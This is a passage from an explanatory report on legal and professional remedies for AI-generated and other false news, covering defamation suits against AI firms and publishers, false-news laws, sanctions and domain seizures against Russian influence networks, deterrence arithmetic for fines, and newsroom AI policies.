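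A case against OpenAI shows how much the warnings can matter. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit over gun rights. According to Tedone (2026), it failed several times and then produced an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025 on three separate grounds. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown fault, and that Walters had admitted suffering no harm.

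The judge counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour. They would probably count against a journalist who ignored them and published, because the newspaper's readers never see them. Lambert cautions that the ruling came from one trial court on unusual facts. The case would have been much harder for OpenAI if Riehl had believed and printed the allegation.

English law is tougher on publishers. Claimants must show serious harm to their reputation but don't have to prove fault, and the publisher must establish a defence, such as truth or a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest. An editor who reported an arrest based only on a chatbot's output would struggle to show that this belief was reasonable. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) noted that claimants have only one year to sue, compared with two in Florida, and that no British court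 had yet given judgment in a libel claim about AI-generated content.

### The lawsuits so far

No court appears to have held a news publisher liable in 2025 or 2026 for text that AI wrote. People who sue over AI falsehoods have mostly sued the companies that make the software. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck settled with Meta in August 2025 and then sued Google. Google failed to get the case dismissed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory that the chatbot's own output is evidence against the company. If courts accept such evidence, a reporter's chat history could matter in a libel case too.

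Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $100 million from Google. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the company alleges that an AI answer described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that customers then cancelled contracts. A German court has held Google liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results. Google has challenged the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

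An older Irish case is closer to journalism. In 2024 the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft, which owns the MSN news portal, and BNN Breaking, a site that used AI to produce news, for running his photograph with a story about another broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) describes a newer defamation case over AI-generated content, which involves a University of Tennessee coach.

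The mishaps in Tobitt's tracker have typically ended with a correction, a deleted article or a lost job. Few badly damaged anyone's reputation, and a prompt correction removes much of the reason to sue. When a newspaper does lose in court, the damages can be large. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a college basketball player whom the New York Times had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to ESPN's *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player* (2026). The Times published the error, which nobody has blamed on AI, in March 2023, more than three years before the verdict.

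### Lies that American law protects

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, America's highest military decoration. This was a crime under federal law, but the Supreme Court struck that law down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four of the six reasoned that false statements are not generally excluded from free-speech protection, that a government able to punish lies simply for being false could draw up a list of forbidden lies, and that false claims should normally be answered with true ones. The other two agreed to strike it down on narrower grounds, so it is unclear how precisely a law would have to be drafted to survive. Governments can still punish lies that do specific harm, as in fraud, perjury and defamation.

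A false story can fall outside all of those. News and Sentinel (2026) traced a Facebook post claiming that Kim Caldwell, who coaches women's basketball at Tennessee, had given $2 million in sponsorship earnings to build a homeless centre. Caldwell replied that it was AI. The post's link led to more fake articles, pop-ups and adverts. Because the story flatters Caldwell, she could hardly sue for defamation, though she might have a claim over the commercial use of her name. A law that banned the story merely for being false would probably fail under *Alvarez*.

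Consumer-protection law can apply to some of these sites because it covers trade. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it nationally, must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, but it doesn't have to prove intent. In 2011 it took action against ten operators of fake news sites whose "reporters" had supposedly tested acai berry diet products. A court later ordered LeadClick, an advertising network whose affiliates used such sites, to pay $11.9 million.

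Unlike those sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon sells nothing. It promotes a candidate for Congress, and political speech has the strongest protection. A sham site funded by adverts falls somewhere in between, since readers pay nothing and the advertisers may have a stronger complaint than its readers. An ordinary newspaper would take a bigger risk if it sold subscriptions by promising that its own reporters write every word and then ran AI text.

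### False-news laws and the journalists they catch

Some countries punish falsehood more directly. Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019, a minister can order the publisher of an online statement to post a correction or take the statement down if the minister considers it false and thinks acting is in the public interest. Ministers can also order platforms to show a correction. The publisher must comply first and can appeal afterwards, to the minister and then to a court. Knowingly spreading a falsehood that is likely to harm interests such as public security or confidence in the government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender used a bot or a fake account to spread it faster.

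Such a law would deal with the story about the mayor's brother much better than a libel suit, because a correction could appear within hours. It would also cover falsehoods that damage nobody's reputation. A correction notice is a truth label, and in experiments truth labels reduced belief in false headlines several times as much as AI labels did.

The drawback is that the minister who orders the correction may also be the subject of the story. Singapore's first order, in November 2019, went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician who had criticised state investments. In December 2024 ministers ordered Bloomberg and three other outlets to correct reports about sales of luxury houses. In 2022 Russia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for "false information" about its army, and Turkey passed a disinformation law with terms of up to three years. One of the first people jailed under the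 Turkish law was Sinan Aygül, a local journalist who had already withdrawn the disputed report and apologised.

A newsroom would treat Aygül's case as an honest error. Under a professional code, the withdrawal and apology would have been most of the remedy.

### Sanctions and seized domains

American authorities have used different laws against foreign propaganda. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that clones real news sites, including the Washington Post at washingtonpost.pm. Prosecutors relied on sanctions law, because the operators worked for people under sanctions, on money-laundering law, because they paid for the domains, and on trademark law, because they copied newspapers' names. They avoided the problem in *Alvarez* because none of these grounds depended on the stories being false, but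 an American who published false stories under an invented newspaper name would have broken none of these laws.

*Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, identified twelve replacement sites with the same names and new endings such as .cc, most of them online within 24 hours of the seizures. Several shared Google Analytics accounts with the seized sites. A month later they were publishing as much as before. However, DFRLab found little sign that anyone on social media engaged with them, and X had suspended many of the accounts involved. An Iranian hacking group's website was also running again a day after the FBI took four of its domains in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

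Doppelganger was still active two years after the seizures. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the security company Alethea, describes clones of one Israeli and two French news outlets that the operators registered in May 2025 and held back for 17 months, until elections were near. Over three days in October, more than 1,000 fake accounts produced an estimated 150,000 posts pushing the network's messages. By 10 October, X's suspensions had cut the number of visible posts to about 38,000. Few real people responded, but the fake articles are in Google's index, where chatbots could find them.

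Sanctions, which usually freeze a person's assets and forbid others to do business with them, have a similar record. In December 2025 the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) sanctioned John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow behind the network of fake local papers. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that files published by hackers eleven months later confirm that a Russian think tank with government ties financed his work. Dougan has little to lose in Europe because he lives in Moscow on Russian money.

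The Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm that runs Doppelganger, has kept working despite being under EU sanctions since 2023. In November 2026 the EU listed it again, along with 24 of its staff and six commentators. The second listing falls under a different legal regime, which could let the EU ban transactions involving the firm's servers and network equipment (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). That might achieve more than another asset freeze, because it would make the work harder even if the staff were not deterred.

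Sanctions can also affect journalists. *Defending Democracy*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a European outlet breaches the EU's sanctions on Russian media if it republishes their content verbatim. In April 2025 the Swiss weekly Die Weltwoche republished verbatim an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about the killings in Bucha, which was legal because Switzerland had not adopted those sanctions. The article was disinformation, but the EU rule depends on a text's source and would apply equally to a true article.

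### How large a fine has to be

A fine enters a publisher's calculation in the same way as the loss of readers after exposure. If breaking a rule earns the publisher *G*, the fine is *F* and the chance of having to pay it is *p*, the fine deters a publisher who cares only about money if

*p* > *G*/*F*.

If an article that hides its use of AI earns $20 more than an honest one would, a $1,000 fine deters when the chance of getting caught is above 2%. For a $5,000 fine, the higher penalty in New York's bill, the chance only has to be above 0.4%. But if outsiders expose one such article in a thousand, the fine has to exceed $20,000.

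It also matters whether the fine applies to each article. If an outlet gains $10,000 from 500 undisclosed AI articles, a single $1,000 fine wouldn't deter it, even if the fine were certain. This calculation may also overstate the effect of large fines. Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to how severe the punishment is, so doubling *p* probably works better than doubling *F*.

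Defamation damages are large enough to deter even when they are very unlikely. Tracing every claim in the Alder Bridge story takes about 40 minutes, which costs $20 at $30 an hour. For an outlet facing damages of $9.25 million, checking is worth the cost if the chance of such a verdict is above about one in 460,000. A small paper with assets of $200,000 can't lose more than it has, so its threshold is one in 10,000. Libel insurance weakens the incentive further unless the insurer requires checks.

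Damages on that scale also deter true stories. If an accurate article about a litigious businessman carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit that costs $100,000 to defend, publishing it costs $1,000 on average, far more than most articles earn. The actual-malice test exists largely to reduce that cost, by shielding publishers from liability for some careless mistakes, including those they make with AI.

For an operator abroad, *p* is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the chance that anyone can then collect the fine. If nobody can collect, the expected fine is zero, whatever its size, and authorities can only reduce *G*. A sham site that earns $300 a day on a $10 domain covers its costs in 48 minutes, so authorities would have to seize it sooner to make it unprofitable. Cutting off its search traffic or adverts works better because the site keeps losing income. Government propagandists, however,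 don't need the site to earn money.

The law can still put pressure on companies that serve the operators and are within its reach, as LeadClick was and as domain registrars and hosts often are. All but one of Doppelganger's replacement sites used the same American provider, Namecheap. Requiring registrars to refuse names that closely copy a recently seized domain would have slowed the network's return with little risk to honest publishers, whereas requiring them to judge whether a customer's news is true would make them censors.

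### Law and professional standards side by side

| | Defamation law | Consumer-protection law | False-news laws | Sanctions and seizures | Professional standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Publishers that a court can find and make pay | Businesses | Anyone within the government's reach | Listed people and their domains | Outlets with a reputation, contract or membership to lose |
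| Trigger | A false claim that harms someone's reputation, usually with fault | A misleading claim that affects customers' choices | A statement that officials or judges consider false | Work for a sanctioned party, or a copied trademark | Breach of a code, policy or contract |
| Who detects breaches | The person harmed | Regulators, customers and rivals | Mostly the government | Investigators and researchers | Readers, colleagues and other journalists |
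| Size of sanction | Up to millions of dollars | Up to millions of dollars | Correction orders, fines or prison | Lost domains, frozen assets | Correction, reprimand, lost work |
| Speed | Often years | Months or years | Hours for an order | Months of investigation | Days for a correction, months for a ruling |
| Danger to press freedom | Moderate, higher where claimants need not prove fault | Low | High | Low to moderate | Low |
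| Record so far | No known judgment against a news publisher over AI text | Penalties for fake news sites that sold diet products | Orders and prison terms against critics and journalists | Sites back within a day | Many corrections after exposure, but little disclosure |

Professional standards have the better record on honest errors that harm no one's reputation, because no law covers most of them. They also work faster. The Times took 16 days to correct the invented Poilievre quotation, which was slow for a newspaper but much quicker than a court case usually is.

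### When courts borrow newsroom rules

To decide whether a publisher was careful, many American courts ask how a reasonably careful journalist would have acted, and lawyers call experienced editors as witnesses. In *Harte-Hanks*, the Supreme Court held that even an extreme departure from professional standards is not enough to prove actual malice, though it can be part of the evidence. Professional standards therefore matter most when a private person sues.

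English courts have done something similar. In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), the House of Lords listed factors for judging responsible journalism, such as the steps a newspaper took to verify a story and whether it asked the subject for comment. The Defamation Act 2013 replaced that defence with a broader one, under which judges must make allowance for editorial judgement. Under the Human Rights Act, a judge considering an order against a newspaper must also take account of any relevant privacy code, which in practice is often the press regulator's voluntary code.

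This gives voluntary rules on AI some of the force they otherwise lack. Lambert advises newsrooms to adopt an AI policy, to vet AI output like information from any other source, and to consider telling readers about it. A newsroom with a record of who compared each quotation with its source has a good answer to a negligence claim. That record would also help it prove to an EU regulator that it qualifies for the labelling exemption.

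A strict policy can also hurt the outlet that wrote it. If a newspaper requires editors to trace every AI-assisted claim and an editor fails to, the person suing can show the jury the policy. A cautious lawyer might advise the newspaper to promise less or publish no policy. But that would be a poor defence if most of the industry had clear rules, because a court could use those instead. Once the Associated Press, the New York Times and the Guardian all require people to check what AI produces, a local paper can hardly argue that it wasn't expected to do the same. Few of the papers in the American audit had a public policy on AI, and a jury could hold the rest to the standards of those that did.
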